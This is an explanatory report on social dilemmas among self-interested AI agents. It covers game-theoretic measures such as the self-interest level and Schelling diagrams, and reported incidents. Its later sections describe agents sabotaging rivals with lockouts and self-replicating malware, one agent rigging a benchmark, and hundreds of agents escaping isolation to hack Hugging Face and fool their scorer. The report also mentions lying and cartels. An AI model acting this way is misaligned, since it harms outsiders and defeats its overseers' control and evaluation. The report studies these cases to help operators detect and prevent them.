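# Predicting and steering self-interested AI agents in multi-agent systems

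## What self-interested AI agents are, and why individual gain can produce collective loss

A self-interested AI agent is a software system that acts to increase its own reward, or the benefit of the person or organisation it works for, without weighing the effect on anyone else. Such an agent is often useful on its own. But when several share a market, a stock of resources or a computer system, they can all do exactly what their designers intended and still end up worse off as a group than they had to be. Social scientists have studied this pattern among people for decades and call it a social dilemma. Most of the vocabulary for the AI case comes from their work and from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

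### Agents, principals and self-interest

In the AI industry, "agent" usually means a language model with tools attached, such as a browser or a payment account. Game theorists use the word more broadly, for anything that selects actions according to a strategy. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader sense even though it studies language models. The broader sense is better for anticipating harm, because a twenty-line script can drain a shared resource as thoroughly as a chatbot can.

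The principal is the party on whose behalf an agent acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) allows the principal to be an individual, a group or some other entity. A program that learns to gather apples in a simulator has a score but no meaningful principal, while an assistant that negotiates a phone bill acts for a customer. The technical term "self-interest" covers both cases. It describes which consequences affect an agent's choices, not the agent's feelings or motives.

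### Where the selfishness comes from

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually adjusts its policy (the rule that turns what it observes into what it does) to collect more reward. If an agent's reward counts only the apples it picks itself, nothing in training discourages it from stripping the orchard. The selfishness comes from the reward, not the learning method. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant of its training algorithm that differs only in giving every agent the sum of all the agents' rewards, so that each is trained to increase the group's total.

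An instruction to serve one user can have the same effect without a reward function, and companies already sell such agents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists Pine AI, which negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices and availability. The paper argues that such an agent must stay loyal to its principal when it talks to other people, and customers will presumably want that. Standard software pipelines also assume one principal and treat any other user as a source of information, not as someone whose interests count, according to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026).

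The instruction can greatly change how often a language model's strategies cooperate. Willis and colleagues had models write strategies for repeated games under either selfish or public-spirited prompts. They ran the strategies for a four-player public goods game against every possible history of opponents' moves over seven rounds. The strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 8% of the time under the selfish prompts and 68% under the public-spirited ones.

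Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its own user cannot prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. Their low-stakes example is an assistant that serves its user perfectly well by reserving a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that the user can decide later and cancel the rest.

Training can also make a model selfish without anyone intending it. Piche and colleagues took several open-source language models that were initially cooperative and trained them with reinforcement learning in three two-player games, rewarding each agent only for its own results. In all three games, average rewards settled at the level that results when both agents act greedily. For one game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers removed the name and relabelled the moves A and B so that the models could not rely on recalling a famous puzzle. The trained agents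 could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that cooperated too readily when set to low reasoning effort. Anyone who later deploys such a trained model gets its selfish habit without the reward function that would explain it.

Hammond and colleagues suggest other ways that agents may become self-interested, though the evidence for these is less direct. Developers may select systems for their ability to beat rivals, and training on human text may pass on biases such as the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Researchers use "disposition" to mean an agent's measured tendency to cooperate or defect across a stated set of situations.

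AI agents can cause collective loss without consciousness or malice. Programs gathering training data for language models competed to download from small code-hosting websites, and their combined traffic took some of the sites down, much like a denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with requests until it is unreachable. Piche and colleagues, who recount the episode, call the traffic accidental and stress that greedy behaviour in their own experiments arose without anyone intending it. An investigator would probably do better to start with such programs' incentives than to search for a hostile purpose.

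### A public goods game with four players

The cleanest illustration involves no learning at all. In a public goods game each player has an endowment and chooses whether to put it into a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed multiplier and then goes out in equal shares to everybody, whoever contributed. To contribute is to cooperate, and to keep the endowment is to defect. Take four players, an endowment of 1 each and a multiplier of 2. A player's payoff is

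(2 × number of contributors) ÷ 4, plus 1 if the player kept the endowment.

If all four contribute, the pool of 4 becomes 8 and each player gets 2. If all four keep their endowments, each has 1. If three contribute and one keeps, the pool of 3 becomes 6, so everyone receives 1.5 and the lone defector, who still has the original 1, ends with 2.5. The choice facing any one player looks like this:

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
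|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

An agent that keeps its unit ends up with 0.5 more in every row than one that contributes it. A contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.5, a quarter of the doubled unit, while the other three agents share the remaining 1.5. Game theorists call keeping the dominant action here because it is the best reply to anything the others might do.

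When everyone takes the dominant action, they reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. If one player starts contributing while the other three do not, that player's payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. Universal contribution is not an equilibrium, because any one player can raise their payoff from 2 to 2.5 by not contributing. So everyone gets 1 in the stable outcome, although everyone would get 2 if all contributed.

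Most of this literature defines social welfare as the unweighted sum of payoffs. In this game, it is 8 when everyone contributes and falls by 1 with each defector, to 4 when everyone defects. This measure ignores how payoffs are distributed. When one player defects, the defector gets 2.5 and the three contributors get 1.5 each, for a total of 7, but an equal split of 7 would count as the same social welfare.

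*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions for a social dilemma: the group does better whenever an agent cooperates instead of defecting; each agent does better by defecting in at least one situation; and everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The four-player game meets all three, and its agents do better by defecting in every situation, which is more than the second condition requires. Dilemmas differ considerably in how strongly they push agents towards defection. One way to measure this is the self-interest level, the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while sharing the rest still makes cooperation worthwhile.

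Group size and repetition both affect how the example applies to real systems. With the multiplier fixed at 2, a contributor gets back 2 divided by the number of players for each unit. That is 0.5 with four players and less than 0.01 with 256, so players in larger groups have less private incentive to contribute, even though universal contribution would still double everyone's money. The table also describes only a single round. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player can choose to contribute only if the others did so in the previous round, and the dominance argument is no longer enough to determine what a self-interested player should do.

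### Shared stocks and games that unfold over time

People harm a public good by contributing too little to it, and a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, a forest or a server's capacity, by taking too much from it. Willis and colleagues use a simple version of the common-pool problem. With four players, the stock starts at its maximum of 16. A restrained player takes an eighth of the stock each round, and an intensive one takes a quarter. If all four show restraint, they remove 8 between them, the remaining 8 grows back to 16, and each player collects 2 every round, or 40 over twenty rounds. If all four harvest intensively, each gets 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the stock has fallen to zero.

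Suppose only one player harvests intensively in the first round, taking 4 instead of 2. The stock then recovers only to 13.5, so a restrained harvest in the next round yields each player about 1.7 instead of 2. One player gains immediately, but all four lose a round later.

A payoff table cannot easily hold a situation like this, because the value of an action depends on how much stock earlier actions have left. The standard tool is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state once all agents have acted, and a reward function for each agent. Agent i tries to maximise its expected discounted total,

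E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the combination of everyone's actions, rᵢ is agent i's reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Often each agent observes only part of the state. Nothing in the formula refers to the rewards of others, and for a self-interested learner that omission is the whole definition.

Learning agents do produce this kind of collective loss in simulation. Willis and colleagues (2025) used Commons Harvest, a simulated orchard where apples grow back faster when more are left in a patch and never return to an emptied one. They added independent learners one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the orchard going in all five training runs, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven. Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the public goods game: the picker gets the whole apple, while everyone shares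 the loss of regrowth, so each picker's share of the damage shrinks as the group grows.

### From payoff tables to simulated worlds

For decades, researchers studied social dilemmas mainly through payoff tables in which "cooperate" and "defect" were single moves. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued that real dilemmas unfold over time, that cooperation comes in degrees, and that the parties must learn how to cooperate or defect as well as whether to. The DeepMind group built two small grid worlds and put a pair of learning agents in each. Each agent learned independently, treating the other as part of the environment.

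In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Either can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so its only use is to collect apples without competition. The experiment varied how fast apples reappeared and how long a removed agent stayed out, then measured how often agents fired after 40 million steps of training. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned aggressive policies when apples were scarce and removals were long.

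In the second world, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are near. Larger bonuses for hunting together and a wider radius led to more joint captures.

To check whether these worlds contained dilemmas, the researchers treated policies trained in peaceful conditions as cooperators and policies trained in harsh ones as defectors. They played these policies against each other and entered the average rewards in a two-by-two table. They then looked for two motives to defect: greed, when exploiting a cooperator yields a higher reward than mutual cooperation, and fear, when mutual defection yields a higher reward than being the only cooperator. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering had both motives, which makes them Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack also produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, along with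 games that had only one of the motives.

Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, which a payoff table could not have shown. Leibo and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of the skills involved. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so agents use the extra capacity for aggression. In Wolfpack, they use it to coordinate with a partner, which is harder than hunting alone. More capable agents are therefore not consistently more or less cooperative, because the effect depends on which behaviour takes more skill.

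It is unclear how far this result generalizes. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each by default, so their "capability" was tiny by current standards, and only two agents played at a time. DeepMind's summary, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), likens the trained agents to economics' perfectly rational "homo economicus". The paper itself is more careful and claims to model only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit". The paper's narrower claim seems right to me, since these agents did not reason about one another's learning.

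 Put plainly, the narrower claim fits the method better.

### Learning agents and language models

The agents of 2017 started with no knowledge and learned entirely by trial and error, each from its own reward. Given enough practice, their behaviour therefore shows what the environment rewards. Agents built on language models start from human text and from further training that instils something like human social norms, and users direct them in words. They can cooperate from the outset in a game where an agent trained from scratch would learn to be greedy, and changing the prompt can alter their behaviour without retraining.

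Because of this difference, a collapse among blank-slate learners is good evidence about the incentives of a setting, but weaker evidence about how a language model will act when first deployed there. The results of Piche and colleagues suggest that the difference narrows once developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on each agent's own reward. However, their games had only two players, and a deployed assistant may never receive such training.

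### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Some multi-agent failures do not come from selfishness. Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, two language models handled driving scenes in which an emergency vehicle needed to pass. One had learned the American convention of pulling to the right, and the other an Indian convention of pulling to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the specialised training. Such agents need a common convention or a way to communicate. Making them more generous would not help, because selfishness did not cause the failure.

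Conflict is failure caused by selfish incentives among agents whose goals differ but overlap. The public goods game and the emptied fishery are both examples. This definition is broader than everyday usage because it covers any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another, even if nobody fought. It is also narrower, because it excludes the outcome in which a lone defector gets 2.5. Every other outcome of the game would leave the defector worse off, even though total welfare has fallen from 8 to 7. Checking only for conflict in this sense will therefore miss some exploitation.

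Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group have reason not to want, as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense. Selfishness can motivate collusion, since each seller earns more if all of them hold back from competing. It is not necessary, though, because agents whose interests already coincide can also work together against their operators. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but warn that greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives themselves are at odds with the outcome people want.

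## Recognising the harm: overused resources, escalating conflict and damage to shared systems

Collective loss among self-interested agents usually looks to an operator like an ordinary fault, such as a slow service, a stalled queue, or a program that keeps reverting to an older version. The table lists three patterns, the sign of each, and the extent of the evidence for it. Only some of this harm has happened in live systems.

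| Pattern | What an operator would see | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse of a common resource | Requests multiply while completed work stays flat | Live websites and a controlled test |
| A race that punishes restraint | Considerate users get worse service and switch to aggressive settings | Simulation, with an older parallel in financial markets |
| Escalation between agents with incompatible tasks | Agents undo one another's changes, then block one another's access | Controlled tests |

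### Overuse: much traffic, little work

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a clear case of overuse. The company's Frontier Red Team, which studies risky behaviour in its Claude models, asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

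The incentive that leads fishers to empty a fishery also leads agents to send too many requests, which congests the shared system. An agent that sent one request a minute would probably do badly against others sending 30 a second.

It is harder to tell how much harm the flood did, because Anthropic gives these figures for a single run and does not say how many jobs an orderly queue would have accepted. If the system could never have handled many more than 117, the agents wasted a great deal of traffic but lost few jobs. An operator therefore needs to know the baseline rate of completed work under light load before treating a high request count as a sign of lost work.

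The same sign can appear among agents that share a goal. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents worked in teams to build a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposed code changes and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few made it into the game because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. No agent in that experiment had anything to gain at a teammate's expense. A buildup of unfinished work shows that agents are getting in one another's way, but finding out whether selfish incentives are responsible requires checking the agents' instructions.

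Overuse has also harmed live websites, though the programs responsible need not be language models. SourceHut, a company that hosts software projects, has published a series of notices about crawlers gathering training data for language models. In January SourceHut (2025) told its users that staff were fending off crawlers instead of developing features, upgrading equipment or answering support emails promptly. In March SourceHut (2025) blocked several cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, and said it was running out of ideas. A week later it installed a filter that makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before the site responds.

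The March notice supports a milder claim than the one Willis and colleagues cite it for, which is that crawlers took some sites down. SourceHut's status page records "168h 30m of downtime", but that is exactly how long the notice was open. According to the company, its countermeasures affected only the website, and programmers who fetched or uploaded code by other routes should have noticed nothing. The damage was a degraded website, awkward restrictions and weeks of staff time.

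The filter gave only temporary relief. SourceHut's *git.sr.ht disrupted by LLM crawler botnets* (2025), a notice from Christmas Eve, reports that a botnet (a network of machines under common control) had got past the usual defences and severely slowed the website. In June SourceHut (2026) disabled a large part of the site's web service to keep the rest running, and warned that ordinary users would be affected. Linux kernel developers also have to deal with bots. Ryabitsev-Prime, who works on their software tools and servers, wrote on kernel.org's social network that the most likely activity at any given time was looking for ways to deal with bots.

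This harm has been observed repeatedly for well over a year. It is less certain that this is a social dilemma, because SourceHut does not identify the companies behind the traffic, and its two latest notices each blame a single botnet. One heavy user can overload a small site even if no one else is competing for its resources. Still, the countermeasures also harmed users who had not caused the overload. A well-behaved program running on a blocked cloud provider lost access along with the programs making excessive requests, and its owner had to email SourceHut to ask for an exception.

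### Races that punish restraint

Such blanket restrictions remove one reason to behave considerately. In a race, an agent does worse by holding back, whatever the others do, so agents that show restraint either fall behind or abandon it.

Willis and colleagues illustrate the problem with an online service that many AI assistants share, each working for a different user. The service limits its total traffic. If too many assistants consume heavily, it slows down for all of them, but an assistant that holds back gives up capacity to unfamiliar assistants with which it cannot negotiate. The assistants make these choices too fast for users to approve each one, but users can compare results and change their instructions.

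The researchers simulated that last step with 512 imaginary users who repeatedly copied the model and instructions of peers with higher payoffs. When the assistants met in groups of 64, public-spirited instructions became rarer, and in the public goods game total welfare settled at 4% of the range between the worst and best possible outcomes. Groups of four did far better. The simulated users had no brand loyalty and could switch freely, so the result shows which way users are pushed but gives little indication of how quickly real customers would move. To catch the same process early, an operator of a shared service could check whether shorter retry intervals are spreading from one customer to the next without those customers getting more work done.

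Automated trading offers a historical parallel. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell steeply and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint account that September. A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. Their trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

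In one 14-second stretch, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. As in the job queue, a great deal of activity hardly changed who held what. Many other automated systems paused or withdrew as prices fell. Each withdrawal was prudent, since a firm that kept offering to buy risked heavy losses, but together they left sellers with almost no buyers. The fall in the futures market ended after the exchange halted trading for five seconds.

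The regulators' account did not settle who was to blame. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, whose deceptive orders they said had contributed to the crash. The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules that people had written, so the crash is evidence about incentives and speed, but not about the dispositions of language models.

### Escalation between agents with incompatible tasks

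Agents can overuse a shared resource without being hostile and without ever noticing one another. In its code-migration experiment, Anthropic studied what happens when agents do notice one another. Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). The researchers told every agent to rewrite a program on a fourth machine, but gave each agent a different programming language to use. No agent knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs for every model.

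All the models quickly concluded that somebody was deliberately obstructing their work, and they began to sabotage one another. Agents shut down rivals' programs, cut off rivals' access and disguised their own interference, sometimes as the work of another agent. Anthropic describes these methods as increasingly aggressive and says they included self-replicating malware.

The researchers sorted the endings into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were among the dozens still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

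The 98% measures only how the runs ended, not how peacefully the agents behaved during them. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out by force, then reversed the lockout before the three made peace. Anthropic says that Mythos-class models often succeeded in locking the others out before resolving the conflict, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner. An operator who looked only at the final state would find a truce and perhaps an apology in the project's records, but would miss the earlier conflict shown in the log from the first hour.

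Passivity is even easier to miss. If one agent finishes its migration and the other two become inactive, the job looks complete to anyone checking only the agent that finished. The change history offers better evidence: the same files switching back and forth between versions, and agents changing one another's permissions without any person asking them to.

A truce can also fail the people the agents work for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions and keep the fastest. In one, the agent writing in Rust chose measures that would look neutral to the others but probably favour its own version. The losing agents conceded and abandoned what their users had asked for. In many of the other truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene, which left the decision with someone entitled to make it.

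### Selfishness or missing information?

There is a good case for calling this conflict a misunderstanding. None of the agents chose its goal. Each followed an instruction that was harmless on its own, and each misread what the others were doing. The agents that made peace typically did so once they recognised that the others had received conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Two human programmers in the same position would probably have discovered the mix-up in casual conversation.

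The job queue can be interpreted similarly. Its agents flooded the system when they had no other way to coordinate, and Anthropic suggests that a forum for agreeing on rules might help. The company adds that this would depend on the agents' instructions, their motives and the underlying model's readiness to collaborate. Communication alone is not enough. In another of the company's tests, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could communicate still defected at the same time and lowered their own rewards.

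Information would not have removed the conflict in the migration experiment either, because one program cannot end up in three languages, but it could have changed how the agents handled it. Still, some agents used force even though they had some information. One copy of Mythos Preview noted that cutting off the others might harm "real colleagues", but kept considering it. The Rust agent already knew exactly what the others wanted when it picked measures that favoured it.

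Self-interest in the technical sense does not require ill will, so the sabotage counts as self-interested even where the saboteur was mistaken about its rivals. The agents appear to have fought because of their narrow instructions, and to have fought harder because of their false beliefs. A useful test would be to tell all three agents about the conflicting orders at the start. If they still sabotaged one another, misunderstanding could not be the main cause.

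The distinction matters to an operator because some remedies are easier than others. Showing agents who else is working on a system and giving them a person to ask is easy and doesn't require changing what they want. This should help when agents have conflicting instructions, but it will do much less for a crawler whose owner already knows that the site is overloaded.

### Agents that helped one another

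In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and together broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was a case of collusion rather than selfishness between agents, because they cooperated extensively, against the wishes of the people running them and in a way that harmed an outsider.

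Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that could not be completed as intended. They believed a program would check how they had reached their answers, and they wanted a general way to deceive it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about that program.

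A method of fooling the scorer would have helped every stuck agent, including those that had done nothing to find it. Because such a method is a public good, one would expect self-interested agents to leave the risky work to others. Wijk and colleagues looked at how the agents divided their efforts and noticed no such free-riding. Agents favoured work that would help with their own tasks, but most shared their findings freely, and explicit trades were rare.

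Several experiments could yield information only if an agent risked failing its own task, and recruiting agents looked for others with little working time left. One recruit still had a very large budget and worried that going ahead would forfeit its chance of success, but it agreed after others urged it on. Another agent arranged for evidence to reach the group after its own run had ended, and in its reasoning described this as altruistic because it would never see the result.

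These cases are real, but the agents often gave up less than it seems. Many volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. The recruit with the large budget reasoned that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero". The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt when it judged the danger to its task too great. An automated review of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour found that 97 had an interest in the scorer and only 21 wanted to help peers or strengthen the group, with some agents counted in both categories. For most of these agents, the same actions helped both the group and themselves.

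The evidence also calls for some caution, because the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read and summarise them. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. They also did not check the classification of motives in detail.

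Why agents would make sacrifices for strangers remains unexplained. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation reports that OpenAI believes training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent played an important part. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) relays three ideas that Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, calls hypotheses: models trained to be agreeable may give in to pressure, models may have absorbed patterns of solidarity from human writing, or developers may have rewarded models for a group's success. The METR investigation did not cover the agents' training.

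The incident is evidence against treating selfishness as the main danger in every system. If more of the agents had kept to their own tasks, fewer would have been available for the attack. Making agents more generous towards one another, without regard for outsiders or the operator's rules, could strengthen this kind of group. An operator would also see different warning signs, such as agents that should be independent taking up work that nobody assigned, or abandoning their own tasks for no visible gain. Overload can still occur in such cases. On 4 July, before the attack, heavy traffic from agents knocked out OpenAI's internal software repository.

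Selfishness may still matter. Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one model, with similar tasks and what they believed was the same scorer, so they had little to compete over. Anthropic's migrating agents were also identical copies, but they had incompatible goals, and they fought. The comparison is loose because the two cases involve different companies' models and very different settings, but it suggests that an operator should ask first whether the agents' goals are compatible, and then who would be harmed if they worked together. Mythos 5 made peace most reliably in the migration experiment, but Anderson points to another case of unapproved coordination, in which copies of it used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute.

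### Forecasts

The evidence for predictions about wider damage is much weaker. Anthropic considers it plausible that interactions among agents will outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make interactions among agents go well. The company expects agents in real-world use to vary more than the ones it tested, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. Greater variety should make them less likely to all flood a queue at once, but it would not make their goals compatible.

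Anderson links future harm to how developers train agents together. Rewarding each agent for its apparent contribution could encourage agents to free-ride, claim false credit and hide useful work. Competitive training could lead agents to exploit other agents and try to gain power over them. He has some evidence for this from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest in which Claude lied and formed cartels after training meant to make it resistant to hostile agents.

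Anderson also predicts that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members, partly because an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help. The July incident fits the first step of that argument, since the agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck. It doesn't support the idea that a group's ambitions then grow, which he calls more speculative. Even with hundreds of members and access to another company's systems, the group kept trying to pass its test over several days.

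## Measuring how strongly a setting rewards selfishness

Warning signs such as a flooded job queue can have causes other than selfishness, so the first practical step is to check whether the setting is a social dilemma at all. The next is to measure how severe the dilemma is. Game theorists have several measures of severity, and researchers have extended one of them to simulated worlds that are too complicated to solve on paper. These measures all describe a setting's incentives, which a particular language model may or may not act on.

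### Is it a social dilemma?

Willis and colleagues (2025) apply their three conditions for a social dilemma to whole policies, which they sort into a cooperative set and a defecting set. Write Rᵢ for agent i's total reward over an episode and U for the sum of all the agents' rewards. Let c stand for a cooperative policy, d for a defecting one, and "others" for whatever combination of policies the remaining agents follow. The setting is a Markov social dilemma if, for every agent i:

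1. U(c, others) > U(d, others) for every combination of the others' policies.
2. Rᵢ(d, others) > Rᵢ(c, others) for at least one combination.
3. Rᵢ(everyone plays c) > Rᵢ(everyone plays d).

Not every definition includes the first condition, that the group always gains when an agent cooperates. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models in simulated worlds with hidden rules, uses an older definition without it. This definition requires that agents do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when defectors exploit them. It also requires that agents gain by defecting when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

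The two definitions can classify the same game differently. *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) constructs a three-player game called Too Many Cooks in Prison. If all three players cooperate, each gets 2, for a total of 6. If one defects, that player gets 4 and the others get 1.5 each, for a total of 7. The older definition counts this game as a social dilemma, but the stricter one does not, because the group does best with exactly one defector. The stricter definition is more useful to an operator, since pushing every agent to cooperate in this game would lower the total, and the players mainly need a way to decide who defects.

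An operator who cannot rerun a system with hand-picked policies can start with its records. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes a simple check. Other things being equal, an agent that contributes more should earn less, while a group that contributes more should earn more. If agents that contribute more do not earn less, selfishness is probably not what keeps contributions low. But records can hide what an agent gives up by contributing, for example when an agent with more computing power than its peers both contributes more and earns more.

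### Drawing and reading a Schelling diagram

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, gives a fuller check. Its horizontal axis shows the number of other agents that cooperate, and its two lines show what an additional agent earns by cooperating and by defecting. In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, the lines plot the two payoff columns of the earlier table. As the number of other cooperators goes from 0 to 3, the payoff for cooperating rises from 0.5 to 2 and the payoff for defecting rises from 1 to 2.5.

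For a simulated world, the lines have to come from experiments. Willis and colleagues (2025) took one trained set of cooperative policies and one of defecting policies, and ran every possible mix, from no cooperators to all cooperators, for 225 episodes each. They plotted a line for the average reward of each type and a third for social welfare.

The three conditions then become visible:

- The welfare curve must rise with every additional cooperator.
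- The defecting line must lie above the cooperating line somewhere.
- The right-hand end of the cooperating line must be higher than the left-hand end of the defecting line. In the public goods game these points are 2 and 1.

The position of the gap also matters, because a gap at the left of the diagram represents fear and a gap at the right represents greed. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both gaps, the Stag Hunt game has only the left one, and the game of Chicken has only the right one. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats fear and greed as separate settings, each adjustable from 0 to 1, so experimenters can vary greed without varying fear. The distinction is also useful outside experiments, because an assurance that others will cooperate may remove fear but does not reduce greed.

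The lines should compare what a player gets from cooperating and from defecting while the other players' choices stay fixed, so the group has one fewer cooperator when the player defects. An easy mistake is to compare cooperators and defectors within the same group. With two contributors among the four players, each contributor gets 1 and each defector gets 2, a difference of 1. But a contributor that switches to defecting also shrinks the pool, so it gets 1.5 and gains only 0.5.

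A diagram also holds only for the policies and rules that produced it. In one of the worlds that Guo and colleagues built, the hidden rules for making tools have 57,657,600 possible versions, and the researchers define a separate pair of lines for each version. An operator who changes a rate limit or a price should therefore redraw the diagram.

### Reward exchange and the self-interest level

The diagram shows whether selfishness pays. To measure how strongly it pays, suppose every agent agrees in advance to keep a share s of whatever it earns and to split the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. Willis and colleagues (2023) call this arrangement reward exchange. Agent i then ends up with

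Rᵢ′ = s × Rᵢ + [(1 − s) ÷ (n − 1)] × (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

At s = 1, each agent keeps all of its own reward and cares only about itself. At s = 1/n, each of the n agents receives an equal share of everyone's reward, so its interests match the group's. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest s at which cooperating is still worthwhile for every agent, whatever the others do. The lower s* is, the more agents must share to make cooperating worthwhile, and the more strongly the setting rewards selfishness. Agents could actually sign a contract to share rewards this way, but here the contract is used to measure the setting.

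The linear public goods game shows how the calculation works. Let there be n players and a multiplier of k, with k smaller than n. A player that contributes its unit gives up 1 and gets k/n back, so its own reward changes by k/n − 1, and it keeps a share s of that change. The other n − 1 players each gain k/n. The contributor receives (1 − s)/(n − 1) of each of those gains, which adds up to (1 − s)k/n. Its total change is

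s(k/n − 1) + (1 − s)k/n = k/n − s.

Contributing therefore pays when s is below k/n, and s* = k/n. With a multiplier of 2, the results are:

| Number of agents | Self-interest level | Share kept when all rewards are pooled | Weight on own reward against each other agent's, at s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.016 | about 2 to 1 |

In a group of 64, each agent would have to pass on about 97% of its earnings before contributing was in its own interest. It would also receive a share of what everyone else earned, so passing on this much would not leave it poor.

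Part of the fall comes from dividing by a larger number. An agent in a group of 64 has 63 others to consider, so the share of weight it gives its own reward has to shrink even if it treats each of them much as before. The last column of the table shows how it would have to weigh its own reward against any one other agent's, and that ratio drops only from 3:1 to about 2:1. Large groups make cooperation harder here mainly because each agent needs a stake in so many others, and less because it has to care much more about each one.

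The effect of group size also depends on how the benefit spreads. In the public goods game, a fixed benefit is divided among more players as the group grows. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) analyses a different game, in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives every other agent the full benefit b. Applying the reward exchange formula to that game gives s* = b ÷ (b + c), which does not depend on the number of agents. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, s* is 0.75 for both 4 and 64 agents. Publishing a fix for software that everyone uses is closer to this second game, since one user's benefit does not reduce another's. An operator should therefore check whether adding agents dilutes the benefit before treating a large group as a warning sign.

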